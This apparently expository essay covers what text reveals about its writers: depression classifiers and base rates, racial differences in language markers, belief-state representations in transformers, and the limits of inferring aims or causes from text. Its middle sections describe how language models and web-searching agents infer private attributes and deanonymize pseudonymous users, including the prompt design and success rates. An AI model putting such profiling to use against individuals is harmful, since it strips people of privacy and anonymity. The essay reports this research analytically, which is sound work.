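Depression is a better test because a medical record can supply evidence from outside the text. For *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) recruited patients at a large urban emergency department who agreed to share their medical records and Facebook posts. For 114 patients diagnosed with depression, they kept only posts from before the diagnosis first appeared in the record. They compared each of these patients with five others who had no such diagnosis, using posts from the same period. After one exclusion, the sample contained 683 people.

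A statistical model trained on the words, two-word phrases and topics in patients' posts reached an AUC of 0.69. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Age, sex and race alone gave 0.57. For the 307 patients with enough posts in every period, posts from the six months just before the diagnosis gave 0.72, and posts from a six-month window ending three months before it gave 0.62.

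The model was about as accurate as screening questionnaires, although the questionnaire figures came from a separate study of elderly people. The medical record is also an imperfect standard, because a diagnosis code might reflect only what a patient told a doctor about past depression, and some patients without a code were probably depressed. The sample was selective too. Staff approached 11,224 people, 2,903 agreed to take part, and only 1,175 of those could log in to Facebook.

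### What a positive result tells you about one writer

Suppose that 10% of the people who write on a forum are depressed. A classifier is "80% accurate", meaning that it flags 80% of the depressed writers and clears 80% of the others. Among 1,000 writers, it correctly flags 80 of the 100 who are depressed and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 who are not. Only 80 of the 260 flagged writers, or 31%, are depressed. In general,

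P(condition | flag) = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c)),

where b is the share of writers who have the condition (the base rate), s is the share of affected writers whom the classifier flags, and c is the share of unaffected writers whom it clears. The classifier is more useful for ruling depression out, since only 20 of the 740 writers it clears, or 2.7%, are depressed.

A program that labelled nobody as depressed would be correct for 90% of these writers, so an accuracy figure means little without the base rate and the rates of false positives and false negatives. The classifier's results would look far better in a test with equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed writers, where 80% of the people it flagged would be depressed.

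An AUC of 0.69 is considerably weaker than this example. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off with equal error rates for the two groups classifies about 64% of each correctly. On a forum where 10% of writers are depressed, a flag would then raise the probability that a writer is depressed from 10% to about 16%. Testing a second post from the same person may add little, because if the classifier flagged the first post for frequent use of "I", it will probably flag the second for the same reason.

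### A marker that works for one group and not another

In the hospital study, patients who later received a diagnosis had used more first-person singular pronouns. Many earlier studies had found the same, but few had checked whether the pattern held for everyone. Rai, Stade and colleagues recruited 868 Americans for *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), half of them Black and half White, matched by age and gender. Participants shared their Facebook posts and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire that measures the severity of depression.

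White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, but Black participants showed no such relationship. Pronoun use varied about as much in both groups, so a lack of variation among Black participants doesn't explain the difference. Five groups of negative words, including words for worthlessness and for feeling like an outsider, also correlated with depression only in White participants.

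To see whether training a separate model on Black people's posts would remedy this, Rai and colleagues trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups, using similar amounts of text. The table shows the correlation between predicted and reported severity.

| Model trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
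| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Both models did badly on Black participants, so underrepresentation in the training data cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps depression affects Black Americans' Facebook posts less, or affects features the models did not measure. In speech, for example, depression might show in tone of voice. Black participants also used "I" more overall, so a single cut-off based on that pronoun would flag more of them whether or not they were depressed.

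These results are difficult to reconcile with the hospital study, in which 70% of the patients were Black. Eichstaedt and colleagues adjusted for race, but they estimated one association between pronouns and depression for all patients, which could hide a difference between racial groups. They also identified depression from doctors' codes instead of a questionnaire, and studied emergency patients instead of people recruited online. Without a study that varies these factors one at a time, nobody can tell which of them matters. A developer who wants to use such a classifier on a new group therefore has to test it on that group first.

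### From a marker to the process behind it

A marker can predict a condition without revealing how the condition affects writing. Among the topics that Eichstaedt and colleagues examined, one with words such as "hospital", "pain" and "surgery" had one of the strongest associations with a later diagnosis of depression. At least three processes could produce it:

- Depression may cause physical complaints, which people then write about.
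- A painful illness may cause both the posts about surgery and the depression.
- People who see doctors often may simply have more chances to receive a diagnosis, while equally depressed people who stay away never get one.

The word "surgery" would predict the medical record equally well in all three cases, but a change in circumstances would affect them differently. Successful treatment for depression should lead to fewer posts about pain in the first case, but not necessarily in the second. In the third, the word would become a weaker predictor if doctors began to screen everyone.

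Psychologists have usually explained the pronoun marker by self-focus, a tendency to dwell on oneself that may cause or prolong depression. The findings on race could mean that self-focus plays a smaller part in depression among Black Americans, or that it plays the same part but doesn't show in their pronouns. Pronoun counts can't distinguish between these possibilities because they don't measure self-focus directly.

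Experiments can test directly whether a person's outlook affects their choice of words. *Promotion and prevention regulatory focus LIWC dictionary. Polish adaptation and validation* reports a study in which researchers prompted people to focus either on achieving gains or on avoiding losses, then counted words associated with each outlook. The words people used differed greatly between the two outlooks, and because the researchers had created the difference in outlook themselves, they could conclude that it influenced word choice. Establishing that the same words identify people who habitually think that way would require a separate comparison with what is known about those people.

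### What language models infer about strangers

A language model, unlike a word counter, can use what a text implies. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that models could infer Reddit users' location, age and income from their comments. GPT-4, then the strongest model, got about 85% of these attributes right with its first guess. However, people had labelled the users by reading the comments, so the score mostly measures agreement with careful readers, who may have been wrong.

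The method needs no training on labelled examples. A version of the prompt in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) contains comments by one author and instructions for the model to act as an expert investigator, reason step by step, and then make three guesses.

In an example from *Beyond Memorization*, a user had mentioned Auckland and the nearby Waitākere Ranges, and the model concluded that the user lived in Auckland. It inferred that the user was male from words such as "bloke". The first inference depends on geography and the second on a generalisation about how men talk. The model wrote that the user's remarks confirmed the location, although people often mention places where they do not live.

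Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that by 2025, a system of four cooperating language-model agents could extract personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. A few such attributes may be enough to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, removed names and links, and gave the summaries to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name for the rest. All 338 had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous.

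People are much easier to identify when they reveal more. In another test, the researchers tried to match people's posts in Reddit's main film community with their posts in smaller film communities, using only the films they discussed. When tuned so that 90% of its answers were correct, the method matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

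Base rates matter here too, because most accounts may have no match. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of the matches, and 90% of those it proposed would be correct. Among 100 million accounts, that would mean 900 correct matches and at most 100 wrong ones, or no more than one error per million accounts. The researchers tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to establish such a low error rate.

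### Recognising an author

Those matches relied on what people wrote about, whereas authorship attribution traditionally relies on how they write. The classic case is the *Federalist* papers, 85 essays supporting the US Constitution that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written twelve of them. In 1964, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace settled the question to most historians' satisfaction by counting function words, such as "upon", "by" and "to", which writers use regardless of subject.

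Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison only about once in five thousand. If each use were independent of the others, a 2,000-word essay by Hamilton would have about a 0.25% chance of lacking the word, and one by Madison about a 67% chance. Its absence from a disputed Federalist essay of that length would then be some 270 times as likely if Madison were the author. But a writer's use of a word varies more from essay to essay than this calculation assumes. Mosteller and Wallace allowed for that and combined the evidence from 30 words, which favoured Madison for all twelve disputed essays. The use of "upon" distinguishes the two men but doesn't explain how either reasoned about the Constitution.

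Mosteller and Wallace had only two candidates and plenty of text by both. Current models can identify an author without a list of candidates. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Given a single review and no web access, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. On a subset of 2,000 reviews, giving it a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

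The models mainly identify people whose writing is already familiar to them. When Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3, it correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same community over the previous year, but only 2% of those by users with none. Guessing a stranger's age from a comment does not require this familiarity.

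Both style and subject matter help identify a text's author. The researchers had another model reword texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. Accuracy on reviews contributed by six researchers fell from about 41% to 15%, so the wording had contained much of the evidence. For short stories, one model's accuracy fell only from 18.6% to 15.8%. A story's themes may identify its author even after rewording, or the rewording may have left too much of the style intact.

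Models can also imitate the people they recognise. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, asked it to write two comments in the style of each, and then asked the same model who had written the comments. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. No human readers judged the imitations. Even a perfect imitation could reproduce a person's favourite phrases and opinions without reproducing the reasoning behind those opinions.

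## Must a good predictor of text learn the process behind it?

A base model is trained only to predict text, but it might also learn to infer who wrote a text and why, because knowing what caused a text makes it easier to predict. Someone who can tell from the first half of a kettle review that the writer is furious will make better guesses about the second half. If this holds generally, a model that predicts text well enough would have to represent the beliefs, aims and circumstances behind it.

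### The argument from prediction

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on a podcast in March 2023 that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Shai, Marzen and colleagues quote the remark in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) and call the intuition natural but not formal.

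The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in the same year, in reply to people who thought that a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the text's writers. One of his examples is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and a secure one is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. To make the list, a person only has to choose some passwords and compute their hashes. A model reading from left to right sees each hash first, so it can predict the password only by reversing the function, which the person never had to do.

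Ordinary text contains milder versions of this problem. Researchers learn the result of an experiment by running it, whereas a model has to predict the result from the written method. A writer may spend a day on a paragraph that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. A writer can make a mistake without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make may take detailed knowledge of that person.

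Predicting a text can therefore be harder than producing it, and a model's skill at prediction isn't limited to what human writers can do. Oh and Linzen (2025) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that current models already predict upcoming words much better than people do, because they have seen far more text and remember it better. As the models' predictions improved, the models became less useful for explaining how people read.

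Yudkowsky also concluded that it would be surprising if models solved such a different and harder task by thinking as people do. An actor can play a forgetful character without being forgetful. Likewise, if Yudkowsky is right, a model could become very good at inferring writers' mental states while using methods unlike anything in the writers' minds.

### What the argument leaves open

Critics mostly accepted that human ability sets no upper limit, but they doubted that much follows from this about actual models. Rock-paper-scissors would in one sense be extraordinarily difficult if each player received the opponent's move in advance in encrypted form, because perfect play would require breaking the encryption. But a program that ignored the message and played at random would still win a third of its games, and training would probably never improve on that.

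Critics also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that a language model's task is harder than being a human. Human brains constantly predict sensory input, and doing that perfectly would require understanding almost everything observable. Both people and language models get by with rough predictions, so comparing perfect text prediction with ordinary human performance is misleading.

Yudkowsky replied that he was arguing only against the belief that learning to imitate human text cannot produce abilities that humans lack. This narrower argument is sound, because better prediction would continue to lower a model's training error well beyond the human level, though this doesn't determine which abilities training will produce.

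Models may still use human methods. A model may predict the outcome of a news story better if it first predicts, step by step, how a person would reason about it. It would then have copied useful steps of thought from its corpus. If a pupil always forgets to carry a digit, the way to predict the pupil's answers with the least computation may be to do the sums with the same faulty procedure. No method can predict random slips with a practical amount of computation.

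### What a latent variable is worth in bits

The mathematics of training shows when a model gains from inferring a latent variable. Let p(x) be the true probability that the next token is x, given the text so far, and q(x) the probability that the model assigns to it. The model's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log₂ q(x) for the token that actually comes next. On average this equals

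−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so no model can do better on average than the process that generated the text (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). Training can reduce only D(p‖q).

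Suppose that half of all reviewers like their kettle. After the words "I would", 90% of those who like it write "recommend", and the other 10% write "return". Among those who dislike it, the proportions are reversed. A model that ignores the reviewer's attitude gives each word a probability of 50%, so its average log loss is 1 bit. A model that has inferred the attitude from earlier sentences has an average loss of only 0.47 bits. Inferring the attitude therefore reduces the average loss at this point in the review by 0.53 bits.

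In general, if X is the next token, Z the latent variable and C whatever the model already uses from the earlier text, being told Z would save an average of

I(X; Z | C) bits.

A model has to infer Z from the text, so its predictions usually improve less than they would if it were given Z. If a rival firm's fake reviews were identical to genuine ones, knowing the reviewer's motive would not improve predictions at all, and even a perfect predictor could ignore it.

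Rare inferences lower the average loss very little, even when they matter a lot in a particular text. If an insight into someone's motives saves 5 bits but is useful only once in ten million tokens, it lowers the average loss by 0.0000005 bits per token. A minor punctuation habit that saves 0.01 bits on every twentieth token lowers it by 0.0005 bits, a thousand times as much. A model with limited capacity would learn the habit first and might never learn the insight.

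A model may also fail to learn inferences that require a lot of computation. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, so a model that could reverse the hash would save 37.6 bits on each password. But a nearly correct method of reversing a secure hash produces a useless answer. Training proceeds by small adjustments that each lower the loss a little, and partial progress towards reversing the hash doesn't lower it.

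Finzi and colleagues therefore measure the information in data relative to an observer with limited computation. Such an observer cannot distinguish the output of a strong pseudorandom generator from noise, even if a short program produced it. The order of the text matters too. If the web page printed each password before its hash, a model could in principle compute the hash, which is easier than recovering the password from the hash. Finzi and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn English better forwards than backwards.

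Limited computation can even lead a model to learn structure that the generating process never used. In Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computation can predict the grid by applying those rules, but one with less does better to learn about the objects that emerge. These include gliders, patterns that travel across the grid but are not part of the rules. Similarly, a language model might learn how complaints usually escalate without learning the thoughts that make each person angrier.

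### Early evidence from small networks

In Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia, tracking the author was easy and useful. If the A and B propositions form equally large sets with no overlap, a network that ignores the author has 1 bit of uncertainty per proposition about which set comes next, or 10 bits per article. Tracking the author's type reduces the total to about 4.9 bits. The network learned to do this. Its internal state encoded the author's type, and altering that state changed which propositions it generated.

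The same reasoning helps explain why the network that Radford and colleagues trained on product reviews developed a unit that tracked sentiment. A reviewer's attitude influences so many words that tracking it greatly reduces prediction error across a corpus of reviews. The network learned to track sentiment while it was still making serious grammatical errors.

Larger models did not always keep track of an author so well. Andreas gave a 2022 version of GPT-3 the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died." In the model's continuation, the mother had always made grilled cheese for the narrator during the narrator's childhood, which contradicts the first sentence.

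### Belief states

Shai and colleagues made Sutskever's intuition precise with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move. Someone who knows all these probabilities still has to infer the current state from the tokens so far. The probabilities that a predictor assigns to the hidden states, given those tokens, are its belief state.

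Their simplest example, the Zero-One-Random process, cycles through three states, S0, S1 and SR. S0 emits 0, S1 emits 1, and SR emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. Before seeing any tokens, a predictor gives each state a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the first token is 1. Either S1 emitted it and the process is now in SR, which has a probability of 1/3, or SR emitted it and the process is now in S0, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives probabilities of 2/3 for SR and 1/3 for S0. Each further token requires the same calculation.

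| Tokens seen | Probability of (S0, S1, SR) | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 1/3 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 |
| 100 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

After the sequence 100, the predictor can determine the state. From then on, its loss is 1 bit on each random token and zero on the other two, an average of 1/3 of a bit per token. A predictor that used only the fact that zeros and ones are equally common would have a loss of 1 bit on every token.

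Predicting this process takes more states than generating it. The generator has three states, but a predictor can pass through seven belief states, and in four of them it is uncertain which state the generator is in. This example makes Yudkowsky's point precise without relying on hash functions or encryption.

The example also shows why a model trained only to predict the next token might learn more than that task requires. After both 10 and 01, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after 01 the process must be in SR, so the token after next is certain to be 0, whereas after 10 it is 0 only a quarter of the time. A model that treated the two histories alike would predict the next token just as well, but would do worse on the one after it.

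To find out whether networks learn belief states, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. One process they used, called Mess3, has three hidden states, and its tokens give only partial evidence of which one is active. Its belief states, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear formula that converts the 64 numbers of a transformer's internal state into probabilities for the three hidden states, and these probabilities formed the same fractal when plotted. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the formula to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

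A second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these states. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these distances (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. Fitting the formula to the belief states favours the first figure, but the formula could not have recovered distinctions that the network lacked.

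These processes had at most five hidden states and three kinds of token. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformers calculate their predictions from the belief states they represent. They point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, so a network's belief states may belong to a simpler model than the one that produced the data.

### How transformers approximate belief states

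Exact updating works through a text one token at a time, calculating each belief state from the previous one, whereas a transformer processes many tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined how single-layer transformers trained on Mess3 processes approximate exact updating with a different calculation. The attention mechanism, which combines information from earlier tokens, made a separate correction to the starting belief for each token. In one case, a token's influence fell by 45% with each step further back. The next part of the network converted the sum of these corrections into something close to the correct belief state.

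Real text depends on many latent variables at once, and tracking every combination of them would require a very large representation. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), five hidden processes jointly determined each token. Representing all combinations of their states would take 242 dimensions, but representing each process separately takes only 10. The transformers used about 10, although nothing in the data marked the processes as separate. Even when the processes were linked, so that treating them separately made predictions worse, the transformers started with separate representations and gradually added dimensions. A language model might therefore learn to track a writer's mood and knowledge well before it learns how one affects the other.

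### Hidden variables in natural language

Nobody knows the true hidden states behind a real corpus, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, made text with a known hidden variable. The base model Gemma 2 generated 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its internal state in one of eight directions, ordered in a ring. Each direction stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on the documents alone.

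A linear formula applied to the transformer's internal state identified the active direction for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An ideal observer that knew both the ring and how each direction changed Gemma's word choices identified it for 76.2%. The formula accounted for about half of the variation in the ideal observer's probabilities (R² = 0.49).

A comparison transformer learned from documents in which the direction could switch to any of the other seven. On the original documents, it reached 52% accuracy and an R² of 0.41. Most of the first transformer's success therefore came from identifying the current direction, and only a small part from having learned which direction tends to follow which. For human text, this would be like identifying that a writer is angry without having learned much about how anger develops.

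Models trained on ordinary text also infer hidden variables that nobody planted in their training data. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small version of Llama 3.2 lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely matched the curve. When the average of the numbers jumped from 300 to 700, the predictions soon moved to the new average but remained too spread out for about 300 tokens, as expected from a predictor that was uncertain what had changed. The researchers could read the inferred average from the model's internal state, and altering that state shifted the predictions.

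Stories are closer to the texts that make up most corpora. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rate, after each sentence of a story, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and rose again after a rescue. Linear formulas could predict these ratings from the model's internal state as it processed the story, before any question about emotion. Adding a "happiness" direction to the internal state changed the ratings that followed.

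Bigelow and colleagues compared the internal state with the model's own ratings, so their experiment shows that the model tracks a story's emotions consistently, but not that it tracks them correctly. A cheerful novelist can also write a sad chapter, and predicting the chapter depends much more on its mood than on the novelist's.

Even when a model tracks the right variable, its method may differ from the one that produced the text. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes research by Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. A simple program could place these breaks by counting characters. Claude also tracks the character count, but represents it as a position on a six-dimensional helix and compares quantities by rotating such curves. The article concludes that "next-token predictor" describes the goal of training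 and gives little information about the calculations inside the trained model. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproduction, but people don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong mechanism

Planetary motion is a good test of whether accurate prediction requires the right mechanism, because physicists know the mechanism. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits. It predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet, to see what law it would generalise to. The formulas that best fitted its answers did not resemble Newton's law of gravitation and differed from one group of solar systems to another.

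Part of the explanation may be technical. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the transformer had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the transformer was given.

With only two past positions as input, the network's internal state contained the gravitational forces almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). With 100, it contained the forces less accurately (about 0.9) but the dimensions of each planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (0.998). The first network had learned something like Newton's explanation of planetary motion, and the second something like Kepler's earlier description of the shape of the orbits. The second network predicted more accurately because fitting an ellipse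 to many positions reduces the effect of errors in any one of them.

In this experiment, the better predictor was therefore further from the mechanism that produced the data. It fits an ellipse to past positions, which works for familiar orbits but cannot predict what would happen if another star passed close by. Language models can receive thousands of earlier tokens as input, so they too may often be able to continue a pattern without representing what leads a writer from one thought to the next.

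Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in models trained on moves from the board game Othello. When they trained one of these models further to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong, yet the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. A perfect predictor could not confuse two such boards for long, because the same move can lead to different legal moves on each. The Othello models predicted well but not perfectly, so the theory of belief states does not guarantee that they track the whole board.

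### Why new theorems do not settle the matter

AI systems have proved theorems that no person had proved, so the achievements of human writers do not limit what a system trained on their text can do. However, developers do not build these systems by text prediction alone. During post-training, a program can check a model's attempted proofs and reward the correct ones, which gives the model information that was not in the corpus. A system may also make thousands of attempts at a problem and keep only the one that works. A new proof could depend on reasoning the model learned from text, on methods it learned from rewards, or on both.

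Testing the base model separately would help, but a poor result could be hard to interpret. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues that post-training changes how language models read out what they represent. If a model solves a problem only after post-training, it may have learned something new or become better at using what it had already learned from text.

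## Can different processes leave the same text?

Networks trained on orbits and Othello games missed structure that their data contained. In other cases the data do not contain the structure, because two different processes would have produced exactly the same text. Statisticians call such processes observationally equivalent. A process is identifiable if unlimited data would distinguish it from every alternative, so no learner can identify a process from text alone if an observationally equivalent one exists.

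Two machines that print the letters H and T prove that different processes can leave the same text. The first has a single internal state and prints each letter with probability 1/2. The second switches at random between two states, calm and angry, but prints each letter with probability 1/2 in both. Both machines therefore print any given string of n letters with probability (1/2)ⁿ, whatever path the second takes through its states. Their outputs have the same statistical distribution at any length, and a perfect predictor of either one has no belief state to update.

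The difference between the machines matters only when something changes. If a repair made the angry state print nothing but T, only the second machine's output would change. Someone who had studied only the old printouts could not have predicted this.

Causes can be equally hard to tell apart. The probability of rain and a slippery pavement together is

p(rain) × p(slippery | rain) = p(slippery) × p(rain | slippery).

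Rain and wet pavement can each be used to predict the other, but wetting the pavement with a hose does not bring rain. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the usual notation for this distinction. If S is how slippery the pavement is and D is how long a sprinkler runs, p(S | D = 10) describes the pavement on days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes, while p(S | do(D = 10)) describes it when someone sets the sprinkler to ten minutes. The season affects the first because it influences both the sprinkler and the rain. Setting the sprinkler by hand removes the season's influence on the sprinkler.

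### Zipf's law and random typing

In most large texts, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common. In the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English from 1961, "the" occurs nearly 70,000 times and "of" just over 36,000 times. This pattern is called Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. He attributed it to a compromise between speakers, who save effort by using a few words for many purposes, and listeners, who save effort if each word has one clear meaning. If he was right, the law reflects how people balance these two kinds of effort.

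In 1957, however, the psychologist George Miller showed that random typing produces almost the same law. Suppose that a keyboard has 26 letters and a space bar, and that each key is equally likely at every stroke. A particular word of k letters, followed by a space, has a probability of (1/27)ᵏ⁺¹. There are 26ᵏ words of that length, and all of them are rarer than any shorter word, so their ranks are around 26ᵏ. Each extra letter therefore multiplies the rank by 26 and divides the frequency by 27, which gives

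frequency ∝ rank^(−ln 27 / ln 26) ≈ rank^(−1.01).

Zipf's law has an exponent of −1. The economist Herbert Simon derived a similar law in 1955 from another process, in which writers reuse each word in proportion to how often it has already appeared.

The coin-flipping machines agree on every statistic, but random typing and English share only Zipf's law, so they are easy to tell apart. Random typing contains "xqz" as often as "the", and "kettle" is no more likely after "electric" than after any other word. Zipf's law is therefore poor evidence for any particular account of how people write, but other features of the same text can still rule some accounts out.

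### A person's aims and a person's errors

A chess player who loses nearly every game may want to win but play badly, as most people would assume, or may want to lose, or may not care about the result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we cannot choose between such explanations from behaviour alone.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and blunders. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation, and looks for a pair that satisfies

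p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner p could produce π whatever the reward function is. The chess player's moves are therefore compatible with any aim.

A player who wanted to lose, but always chose moves as if trying to win, would make exactly the same moves as an ordinary bad player. Expecting a player who wants to lose to give the queen away at once assumes that the player is good at losing.

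This second explanation sounds contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, the confused loser is about as simple as the ordinary bad player, because a program can turn one into the other just by reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back.

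Some of the simplest explanations of the player's moves are ones nobody would accept. For example, the player might want to make precisely these moves and succeed every time, or might want nothing and make them anyway. Both explanations are little longer than a description of the moves, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, because every explanation has to reproduce the moves.

An explanation that people would accept probably has to be longer, since it must specify the player's errors in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Their example is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to explain, among other things, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A strong preference for simplicity could therefore lead a learner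 away from the sensible explanation.

More games would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the player would do in every position. A language model that predicted chess moves perfectly would have the same problem. The observer cannot work out the player's aims because the moves result from an unknown mixture of aims and errors. If the observer knew that the player planned perfectly, watching the player in enough different situations would reveal those aims, apart from the scale used to measure them.

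The chess player might also write, "I was trying to win," but writing is behaviour too, so the same argument applies to it. Even so, people often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and mistakes that they did not get from observation, and suggest building such assumptions into the learner. The novels, match reports and gossip in a corpus are full of judgements that rest on these assumptions. A language model could learn from them to judge the chess player as most people would, although the text could not prove that most people are right.

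### What the writer knew and the reader does not

A writer may act on information that the text doesn't record. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this misleads a model that imitates the writer. In its example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records contain only which box the expert opened and what was in it, so half of them read "box 1, prize" and half read "box 2, prize".

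A model trained on these records learns that each box is equally likely to be opened and that a prize always follows. As a prediction about the expert, this is perfect. Now let the model choose. It picks box 1 at random, since it does not know where the prize is, and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box opened, the two calculations are

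P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1,

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1/2,

summing over both positions of the prize. In the first calculation, the choice of box is evidence of where the prize is, because an expert made it. In the second it is no evidence at all. Ortega and colleagues call the model's mistake a self-delusion. Its cause is hidden confounding: an unrecorded variable, here the position of the prize, influences both the action and the result.

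The records can't show which calculation is right. If the expert had chosen a box first and someone had then put the prize in it, the records would have been the same, and the model's confidence would have been justified. Ortega and colleagues point out that predicting an action's effect therefore requires knowing the causal structure.

Another simulation used a slot machine with five levers, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulled the best lever 60% of the time. A model that treated its own past choices as the expert's settled on the wrong lever in two of three sample runs. When it treated them as its own interventions and learned only from the payouts, it ended up pulling mostly the best lever in all three.

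Language models can make the same mistake with facts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author have usually seen the name somewhere, so a name in a corpus is good evidence of who wrote the paper. The model then treats its own guess as such evidence and continues as if Maxwell were the author.

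The hidden variable can also be the writer's skill. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which players choose three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If the recorded players chose at random, one in eight won with three diamonds and two in eight won after starting with a heart. Two-thirds of the winners began with a heart, so a model that imitates winners will usually begin with one too, even though it could win every time with diamonds. Starting with a diamond looks risky in the records because most players who did so later chose a heart.

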